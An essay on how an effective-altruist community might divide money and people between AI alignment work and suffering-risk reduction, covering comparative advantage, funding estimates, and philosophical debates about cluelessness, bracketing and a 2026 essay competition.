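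However, a dollar may do more good at one organisation than the other. If Ana thinks it does more than three times as much good at the alignment organisation, she should work there. That judgement depends partly on population ethics, so two people with the same job offers and skills could reasonably choose differently. 80,000 Hours also recommends asking what the other candidates would do if they didn't get the job.

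### Working on someone else's priority

The person best suited to a job may not think it is the most important one. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* gives the hypothetical example of Allison, who cares most about farmed animals but has a doctorate in machine learning, and Bettina, an economist and former animal activist who now cares most about AI. Each could find a job in her preferred cause, but both causes will probably make more progress if Allison works on AI and Bettina works on factory farming.

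A similar swap could help with a package. A downside-focused expert in machine learning could work on alignment while an upside-focused game theorist worked on bargaining between AIs. This swap is riskier than Allison's. She only considers AI less important, but the downside-focused expert may fear that alignment work does harm. The expert should agree only if the game theorist's contribution is likely to outweigh that harm.

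People might also do worse work on a cause they don't believe in. A commenter on the post, who worked on preventing biological disasters despite considering AI a bigger risk, thought such swaps were easier between similar causes. They had struggled with motivation in public health, though they admired the work. Alignment and s-risk research are similar enough that many people could probably find both interesting.

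According to the post, a more serious obstacle is that hardly anyone makes these swaps, so nobody expects others to return the favor. The post suggests giving people more credit for working outside their preferred cause, or finding a donor who will fund the cause they leave in return. For instance, a downside-focused expert could take an alignment job on condition that a donor funds research on surrogate goals. This is easier to arrange than a direct exchange, which requires two people with the right skills and opposite preferences to be looking for work at the same time.

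Comparative advantage can also change as other people join. In another commenter's example, C is 50% better than D at operations and 75% better at research, but goes into operations because the community is short of operations staff. Then E, who is better at operations than C, joins. C would now be more useful in research but can't easily return to it. Someone who leaves alignment for s-risk work faces less of this risk if their skills stay useful in both fields.

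### Can a community choose?

The portfolio approach makes the community sound like a single person deciding what to do. Hilary Greaves separates two ideas that this could involve. She accepts that some of the best ways of doing good require people to coordinate deliberately, but rejects the idea that we have to treat groups as agents, not just as collections of individuals.

Her position is compatible with everything Ana needs from the portfolio approach. Ana can ask what would happen if she took each job, including how other people would respond. Knowing the community's ideal division of labour may help her answer, but it doesn't oblige her to fill a gap.

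In *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, St Jules has a similar reason for doubting that people should decide as a community. Moral reasons either depend on who is acting or apply to everyone, so none belong to one particular group. If the community as a whole had to be robustly positive, its members might have to work on the priorities of any moral view on which its current work could be harmful, and many more of them might have to focus on animals and s-risks. Without such a duty, an upside-focused researcher needs another reason to change focus, such as uncertainty about values or an agreement with downside-focused people.

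A person's comparative advantage also depends on which group they compare themselves with. If the group is only Ana and Ben, Ben should work on s-risks. But suppose it also includes Cleo, who can produce 1 unit of alignment work or 10 units of s-risk work. If Cleo can do all the s-risk work the group needs, Ben should work on alignment. Most people belong to several overlapping communities, and 80,000 Hours recommends giving more weight to those whose aims are closest to their own. *Comparative advantage in the talent market* warns that people often compare themselves only with their friends, who tend to have the same skills.

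Funders still need to coordinate to avoid counting the same project twice. Suppose two funders each pay for alignment work that might cause 1.5 units of suffering, and both count on the same s-risk project, which prevents 2 units, to offset this. Each concludes that its own package prevents at least half a unit, but together they could cause 1 unit. 80,000 Hours suggests treating groups that depend on each other like this as a single agent when assigning credit. The funders can do so without believing that they actually form a single moral agent.

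### Where the money and people are

People deciding which way to move need to know how the community divides its resources now. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, updated on November 1, 2026, lists estimates of how much the main charitable funders give. Coefficient Giving, by far the largest, gave $409 million in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026, including some money for other catastrophic risks. The listed totals add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Many of these figures are guesses, and some grants appear twice because one funder gives through another.

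*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time staff work on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. These estimates are based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles, published research and a good deal of intuition. A commenter calculated from past revisions that the technical estimate might be too low by 50–100%.

The same analysis counts five people at the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Center for Reducing Suffering (2025), which isn't on the list, had seven team members, equivalent to about five full-time staff. Its annual budget had been about $125,000, which one of its founders said was possible because many staff worked part-time and he didn't need a regular salary. It expected to need at least $200,000 the following year. Together, the two organisations have about one full-time worker for every 60 in technical AI safety.

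In 2022, Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours estimated that fewer than 50 people worldwide worked on s-risks, when about 400 worked on AI safety as a whole. AI safety has grown a lot since then, so if there are still no more than 50 people working on s-risks, their number is equal to less than 5% of the AI safety workforce.

Estimates of s-risk funding depend on what counts as s-risk work. Macroscopic, a Swiss foundation, gave about $30 million in 2025 and planned to give up to $100 million in 2026. According to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, it focuses on conflict, misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and the welfare of AI systems. Much of this could reduce s-risks, but Macroscopic also funds work on animal welfare and democracy. The s-risk share of the 2025 total would be about 5% if all of Macroscopic's grants were counted, and far smaller if only the two specialist organisations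 were.

Larger funders also support related work without calling it s-risk reduction. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, the Cooperative AI Foundation and others offered up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting AI systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency* page lists Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund as donors, so some general AI safety funders already pay for both alignment work and s-risk reduction.

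These shares look small given the community's moral views. In the 2019 survey that Rethink Priorities used for its Moral Parliament Tool, about a sixth of respondents were negative utilitarians. But the survey covered effective altruists in general, many of whom don't work on AI, and people who want to reduce suffering may prefer to work on factory farming. The survey is also seven years old. In addition, most of the money comes from a few large donors, whose views may be quite different.

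A small share doesn't prove that a field is neglected. *Is AI safety still neglected* includes the argument that if returns are logarithmic, a problem ten times as large should get ten times the resources. On that assumption, one more person does more good at the two s-risk organisations than in technical AI safety only if the problem they work on is at least a sixtieth as important, after allowing for how much anyone can do about it. Someone could easily believe it is that important without being downside-focused.

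Assuming logarithmic returns may be too optimistic for such a small field, though. In 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk received a record number of applications for its summer fellowship but took only four people, to keep its hiring and supervision standards high. Another beginner might therefore add little, while an experienced alignment researcher who could supervise others might add a lot. This supports Gloor's appeal to alignment researchers, but such researchers are probably also hard to replace in alignment.

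With one s-risk worker for every 60 technical safety researchers, each s-risk worker would have to prevent more than 60 times as much suffering as the average safety researcher might cause for the package to reduce suffering overall. If targeted s-risk work is that effective, the community may already have a robustly positive package. Nobody has measured either quantity, so we can't tell from the current allocation whether it does.

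The balance between money and people may soon change, which could affect who should donate and who should do direct work. In an example from 80,000 Hours, 30 people could each do 3 units of direct work or earn $4 to donate, and another 30 could each do 1 unit or earn $2. Each direct worker costs $2. The community does best if the second group funds the first group's direct work, which produces 90 units, even though the first group could earn more. But with $120 from outside donors, all 60 people could do direct work and produce 120 units.

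The technology news site TNW reported a projection that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees could together give about $37 billion a year, based on charitable assets of $370 billion and a 10% annual payout. If even a small part of that went to s-risks, the field would need researchers and supervisors more than donors. A downside-focused person who could either do research or earn money to donate would then have a stronger reason to do research.

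## Whether any package can be known to do good

Deciding how much money and labour s-risk work should get only makes sense if we can tell whether the work does good. Some philosophers argue that we can't, because we are clueless about the long-term effects of our actions, meaning that we have no justified view on whether one act has better expected consequences than another. If this is true of both targeted s-risk measures and alignment work, we can't know that a package combining them is robustly positive.

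### Simple and complex cluelessness

Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of cluelessness. The first is simple cluelessness. Suppose you help a stranger across a road and hold up a few drivers. The delay could change which children those drivers go on to have, and one of those children could become a tyrant. But walking past the stranger could also lead to a tyrant, and you have no reason to think one more likely than the other. These possibilities cancel out in expectation, so you can decide based on what you do know, which is that the stranger wants to cross.

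Cluelessness is complex when there are reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria, for example, might increase the population, which could speed up technological progress or use up resources. *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (Lewis 2023) explains why this is a problem for anyone who judges acts by their consequences. We know enough about such effects to doubt that they cancel out, and they probably matter more than the effects we can assess.

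Our cluelessness about alignment work looks complex. An AI that cares about suffering might run fewer miserable programs, but an almost aligned AI might create far more of them. These specific mechanisms work in opposite directions, and it would be a coincidence if they were equally strong.

### Mogensen's donation case

Someone who can't justify any single probability can use every probability that fits the evidence, which gives a range of expected values. The evidence may not be enough to determine one correct figure, so this range isn't a margin of error around one.

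*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) assigns numbers to an example from Mogensen. You can give to the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets, or to Make-A-Wish, which grants wishes to critically ill children. Whichever you choose, the future is worth −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't.

| Donation | Benefit to a child now | Chance that resources run out | Expected total |
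|---|---|---|---|
| Make-A-Wish | 1 | 30% | 6 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | 10 | 30% to 80% | −60 to 15 |

The malaria charity does ten times as much good today, but it does more good overall only if the chance that resources run out is below 36%. Some defensible probabilities are above 36% and some are below, so the maximality rule permits either donation.

Little in the example is specific to malaria. If most acts could change the far future by amounts that nobody can estimate precisely, maximality permits almost all of them, including doing nothing. Mogensen concluded in *Maximal Cluelessness* that we lack a compelling decision theory that is consistent with longtermism and doesn't understate the depth of our uncertainty.

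### What hedging assumes

The two-project package relied on having, for each view, a project known to do good on that view, so hedging may not help here, even though it was designed for ranges. Suppose the targeted measure's 4 units of good on the downside-focused view count only the effects people have thought of, and other effects could add anything from −6 to 6. The total could then be anywhere from −2 to 10, and spending more on the measure might only add to the harm.

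A community needs less if its projects fail in different circumstances, as with St Jules's pair of projects that offset each other. The next table gives invented scores on the downside-focused view.

| Situation | Alignment work | Targeted measure | Even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near misses are common | −4 | 6 | 1 |
| Near misses are rare | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| A danger nobody has thought of | −3 | −2 | −2.5 |

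If only the first two situations are possible, an even split is sure to do 1 unit of good. But if the probability of the third could be above about 29%, an even split might do harm in expectation, and so might any other division of the money.

To know that a package of projects does good, we have to show that no defensible set of probabilities makes it harmful overall, but we don't have to know whether each project does good. People who think we are clueless deny that we can show this.

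### The unawareness argument

The most developed version of this challenge comes from DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*. It is aimed at impartial altruists, who want the best total consequences for everyone, wherever and whenever they live. The argument has three premises:

1. To justify preferring one act to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the possible consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
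2. If our understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, we have no argument for expecting that value to be higher, lower or equal.
3. Our understanding is that coarse for any pair of acts.

It follows that impartial altruism can't justify preferring any act to any other.

The third premise rests on what DiGiovanni calls unawareness, which has two parts. We think about the future in broad categories, such as "a misaligned AI takes over", that cover outcomes of vastly different value. There are also possibilities nobody has thought of. DiGiovanni expects some of them to be important, because altruists have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of a project. For example, someone who had never heard of near misses might have been confident that alignment work could only reduce suffering.

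DiGiovanni argues that we can't ignore unknown considerations on the grounds that they are as likely to help as to harm, because the next discovery would upset that balance. Suppose you assume that everything you have missed about surrogate goals cancels out, and then you learn of a new way they could backfire. This discovery is also evidence about what else you have missed. It might mean that bargaining between AIs is more dangerous than you thought, or that you have mostly been noticing dangers and overlooking benefits. The remaining unknowns would still cancel out only if these two lessons were exactly equal in strength. People also tend to come up with ideas they find interesting, so the considerations they know about aren't a representative sample.

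The argument applies to targeted measures as much as to alignment work. As in the three-futures example, a good aim doesn't guarantee a good result. A surrogate goal might protect an AI against the threats that researchers have imagined, but it might also affect which AI ends up controlling space, or how that AI treats agents that nobody has considered. DiGiovanni, who works on safe Pareto improvements, doesn't exempt them from the argument.

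Perhaps we only need to leave wiser people or AIs in a good position to repair our mistakes later. DiGiovanni replies that some harms are irreversible, and that our successors may not share our values. Raising money or training researchers to help them could also influence events that permanently set the course of the future before our successors can act.

### Does the argument prove too much?

People plan careers and run shops without having thought of everything, and we don't call them clueless. DiGiovanni treats the difference between these decisions and longtermist ones as a matter of degree. A comparison becomes arbitrary once it depends on how we choose to fill in details that the evidence leaves open. A shopkeeper knows how customers behave and has seen similar decisions work out, but we have no such knowledge or experience of civilisations run by superintelligent AI.

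Critics have also suggested that our judgements need only be slightly better than chance to be worth following. DiGiovanni answers that we have no direct evidence that our judgements on this scale are better than chance. Others say that we have to choose something anyway. He agrees, but replies that this gives us no impartial reason to choose one option over another.

The third premise is still a very strong claim, because a single pair of real acts that we could compare would refute it. Buhler (2026), in *The Train to Arbitraryland*, suggests looking for the point where justified preferences become arbitrary. Buhler starts with a button certain to cause a catastrophe and gradually adds realistic doubts and ways to backfire. Among s-risk measures, fixing a reversed sign in an AI about to take control of the world would be fairly close to the button case. Changing how future AIs bargain is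 much further from it, and most of today's research is at least as far.

DiGiovanni thinks rules against dishonesty and virtues such as compassion can still guide us, because they don't depend on adding up consequences across the universe. He also points out that people who reject the argument should work out which premise they reject. Someone who thinks best guesses are good enough should look for whatever does the most good after considering as many strange possibilities as they can. That person can use expected values again, but Landsburg's argument for putting all the money into one project then applies too, so they would need some other reason to fund a package.

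### Leaving out the effects we can't judge

Most people would still choose the malaria charity over Make-A-Wish, because they can see what bed nets do and have no idea how either donation affects the distant future. Kollin and colleagues turn this intuition into a theory called bracketing, which has two versions.

In bottom-up bracketing, we compare the options for each beneficiary separately, leave out everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, and add up the results for the rest. In top-down bracketing, we look for the largest groups of beneficiaries for which one option clearly has the better total or the totals are clearly equal. We then prefer an option if it is at least as good for all these groups and better for at least one. Both versions leave out future generations in the donation case, so the malaria charity wins by 10 to 1.

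The two versions can also conflict. In the next example, nobody can say anything about how likely an event is, so its probability could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

| Option | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, if the event happens | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| A, if it doesn't | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| B, if the event happens | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B, if it doesn't | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

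Person 1 is clearly better off with A. Which option is better for person 2 or person 3 depends on the unknown probability, so bottom-up bracketing leaves both out and chooses A. But B has the higher total whatever happens, which is why Kollin and colleagues reject the bottom-up version. The top-down version chooses B because the comparison is clear for all three people taken together.

*Bottom-Up Bracketing*, by the pseudonymous Impartial Partially (2026), defends the version they rejected. It argues that if our reasons for helping come from individuals, person 1 has a complaint against B, while neither of the others has one against A. The essay shared second prize in a competition on cluelessness (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026, *Results*), but Mogensen, one of the judges, wasn't convinced by a case of this kind. If we call whoever would end up with 20 under B "Twiggy", A is certain to be worse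 for Twiggy. The answer therefore depends on how we pick out individuals.

Top-down bracketing also has an odd implication. If we add a fourth person in exactly the same position as person 1, it ranks A above B when we consider only persons 1 and 2, or only persons 3 and 4, but B above A when we consider all four. Kollin and colleagues accept this because persons 2 and 3 provide a strong reason for B only when we consider them together.

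Both versions can also rank options in a circle. In this example, nobody can narrow down the ranges or say how they are related.

| Project | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −5 to 5 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −5 to 5 |
| C | −5 to 5 | 0 | 1 |

Only person 1 has a clear stake in the choice between A and B, so A ranks above B. Likewise, B ranks above C because of person 2, and C ranks above A because of person 3. Someone who started with A might then swap it for C, swap C for B, and swap B for a version of A that is slightly worse for everyone. Kollin and colleagues show that a natural extension of bracketing to series of choices avoids such losses, though the circular rankings remain.

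### What bracketing would do to the package

Kollin and colleagues argue that bracketing favours near-term work over longtermism, because the effects we can't judge are mostly in the far future. This would count against both parts of the package, which mainly aim to help beings who don't exist yet.

Under bracketing, alignment work might keep part of its justification. A misaligned AI could kill everyone alive today, and preventing that might be clearly good for them, though this assumes that the work lowers the risk. Most targeted measures against s-risks have no comparable benefit for living people, and bracketing would also leave out the suffering of future minds that those measures were meant to offset. A community that accepted bracketing might fund some alignment work to protect living people and spend the rest of its money on present-day problems, such as factory farming.

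But it isn't clear that bracketing supports this advice. The donation example treats the whole future as one beneficiary, which makes the future easy to leave out. If we count future people separately, a donation seems to be good for some of them and bad for others, and we again don't know how the benefits and harms balance. DiGiovanni raised this point as a judge of the competition, and doubts that the best-motivated versions of bracketing will settle what we should do. He also finds it more plausible to count moments of people's lives than whole people. Kollin and colleagues suggest counting regions of space and time, partly because our actions affect who will be born.

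### Leaving out moral views that give no verdict

DiGiovanni has applied the same idea to moral uncertainty, under the name metanormative bracketing. A view here consists of a moral theory and standards for forming beliefs and making decisions, and we leave out views that can't compare the options.

Suppose a donor has promised to help fund a package as part of a moral trade. The donor has 90% credence in an impartial view on which funding the package, compared with doing nothing, is worth anything from −10 to 10. The other 10% is in a view on which keeping the promise is worth 2. Assume for simplicity that the views share a scale. Expected choiceworthiness then runs from

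0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 2 = −8.8

to 9.2, so the donor's uncertainty on the first view prevents any overall verdict. With metanormative bracketing, the donor sets that view aside because it can't rank the options. The second view favors the package, so the donor should pay.

When there are more than two views, we look for the largest sets of views that together favor one option. *Impartial Partially* objects that a view with no verdict of its own can remain in one of these sets and influence the result. It proposes leaving out every such view before combining the others.

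Metanormative bracketing could justify funding Gloor's package, but for reasons that have little to do with whether it reduces suffering in the far future. A donor might support it to keep an agreement, or because they accept a duty to take reasonable precautions on behalf of people with other values. A donor with no such commitments might find that their remaining views favor helping people or animals nearby.

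Some people also have credence in a view on which best guesses about the far future are good enough to rank the options. Because the stakes are enormous on that view, their credence in it could be enough to favor longtermist work. DiGiovanni isn't confident that choosing longtermist work for this reason would be a mistake, but currently thinks the reasons for near-term work are stronger.

The result may also depend on how we count views. If we count impartial altruism as one view, we leave it out. If we split it into concern for people alive now and concern for everyone who comes later, the first part might give a verdict, and we would then keep it. Judging by its title, one competition entry listed on EA Forum's *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026) argues that the near-term conclusion no longer holds once we add a rule for dividing views.

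### The 2026 competition

The competition invited critics to attack DiGiovanni's argument or propose a way to live with it, and drew 76 essays. The judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, a co-author of the paper on bracketing. Besides the ordinary prizes, Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing*, offered one of up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or a constructive solution as promising as bracketing. The judges didn't award it, and Aldred and Tremlett report that the entries had not significantly changed the judges' minds. All three had already published work defending or developing ideas about cluelessness, so their verdict is only weak evidence that the argument is sound.

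In an essay that won first prize, Elliott Thornley accepts sets of probabilities but denies that they leave every act permissible. If an act isn't the best available on any defensible probabilities, then under standard assumptions some random mixture of other acts beats it on all of them. In the first two rows of the near-miss table, for example, neither project beats doing nothing in both situations, but choosing between them with a coin flip would have an expected value of 1 unit in each. A funder doesn't need the coin, because splitting the budget has the same expected value if returns are constant.

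This makes a package easier to defend, because its supporters don't have to show that either project does good by itself. They only have to show that no defensible probabilities make doing nothing the best option. DiGiovanni could reply that the third row describes a defensible possibility, in which case doing nothing would sometimes be best.

Thornley also recommends choosing an act that is better than every alternative on at least one defensible set of probabilities. Clifton considers this a very weak reason to choose an act, because the same act could be terrible on another set. His example is a researcher deciding whether to stay at a relatively responsible AI lab or leave and campaign for a pause. The recommendation also suits packages poorly, because unless returns diminish, splitting resources is never the single best option on any set of probabilities, and Thornley's advice would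 lead to putting everything into one project.

Vinding (2026), in *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which also shared second prize, attacks maximality directly. Imagine that an act's expected effect ranges from adding a nanosecond of torture to preventing a lifetime of it for a whole group. Maximality permits doing nothing, because one end of the range is very slightly bad. Vinding would let justification come in degrees. If an act's expected value compared with doing nothing runs from *l* to *u*, with zero in between, one simple measure is

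(*u* + *l*)/(*u* − *l*),

which runs from −1 to 1. The targeted measure with a range of −2 to 10 scores 0.67, so there is fairly strong reason to fund it even though it might do harm.

The score depends on where the range ends. If unknown effects could add anything from −1,000 to 1,000 to the measure's 4 units, the total ranges from −996 to 1,004 and the measure scores 0.004. If the top of that range were 990 instead, the score would be slightly negative. DiGiovanni makes a similar objection, as he sees no reason to think that the good end is further from zero than the bad end. Vinding replies that the evidence for the most plausible strategies is stronger than the evidence against them. He would spread resources over several strategies, especially doing research to improve our estimates and building up money and people that can move to new projects later. He also mentions making AI systems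 robustly cooperative and helping powerful groups bargain peacefully, which overlap with the targeted measures. Of the winning entries, his is the most favorable to a package.

The shortlisted essay *Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) compares learning a new argument to getting the result of a calculation we hadn't yet done, since we often already had the relevant facts. If West is right, more thinking could improve our estimates of what a package does, though it might also keep reversing them.

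Toby Crisford, also on the shortlist, argued for ignoring unawareness on practical grounds. Imagine a gambler with no memories who sees 99 red balls come out of a box of 100 and has to bet on the last one. If every possible arrangement of red and blue balls was equally likely at the start, the last ball has a 50% chance of being red, whatever colour the others were. If simple patterns were more likely, red is a very good bet. The gambler may be unable to show that the second assumption is correct, but evidence is useful only if it is, so it makes sense to act on it.

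Crisford similarly proposes assuming that most choices make only a modest difference to the world. Strong evidence can overturn this assumption, but speculative arguments that could easily point the other way barely affect it. Crisford intends this to answer DiGiovanni's complaint that it isn't clear what ignoring unawareness would involve. DiGiovanni rejects similar appeals to simplicity, because many small and complicated effects could together outweigh the obvious ones.

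Crisford's approach lets people act, but it would favor bed nets by a wide margin over alignment and s-risk work. The case for alignment and s-risk work depends on small changes in the probability of enormous outcomes, and on estimates that could have the wrong sign. Targeted measures would count for more only once researchers had solid evidence of their effects, for example from tests on the AI systems whose behavior the measures are supposed to change.
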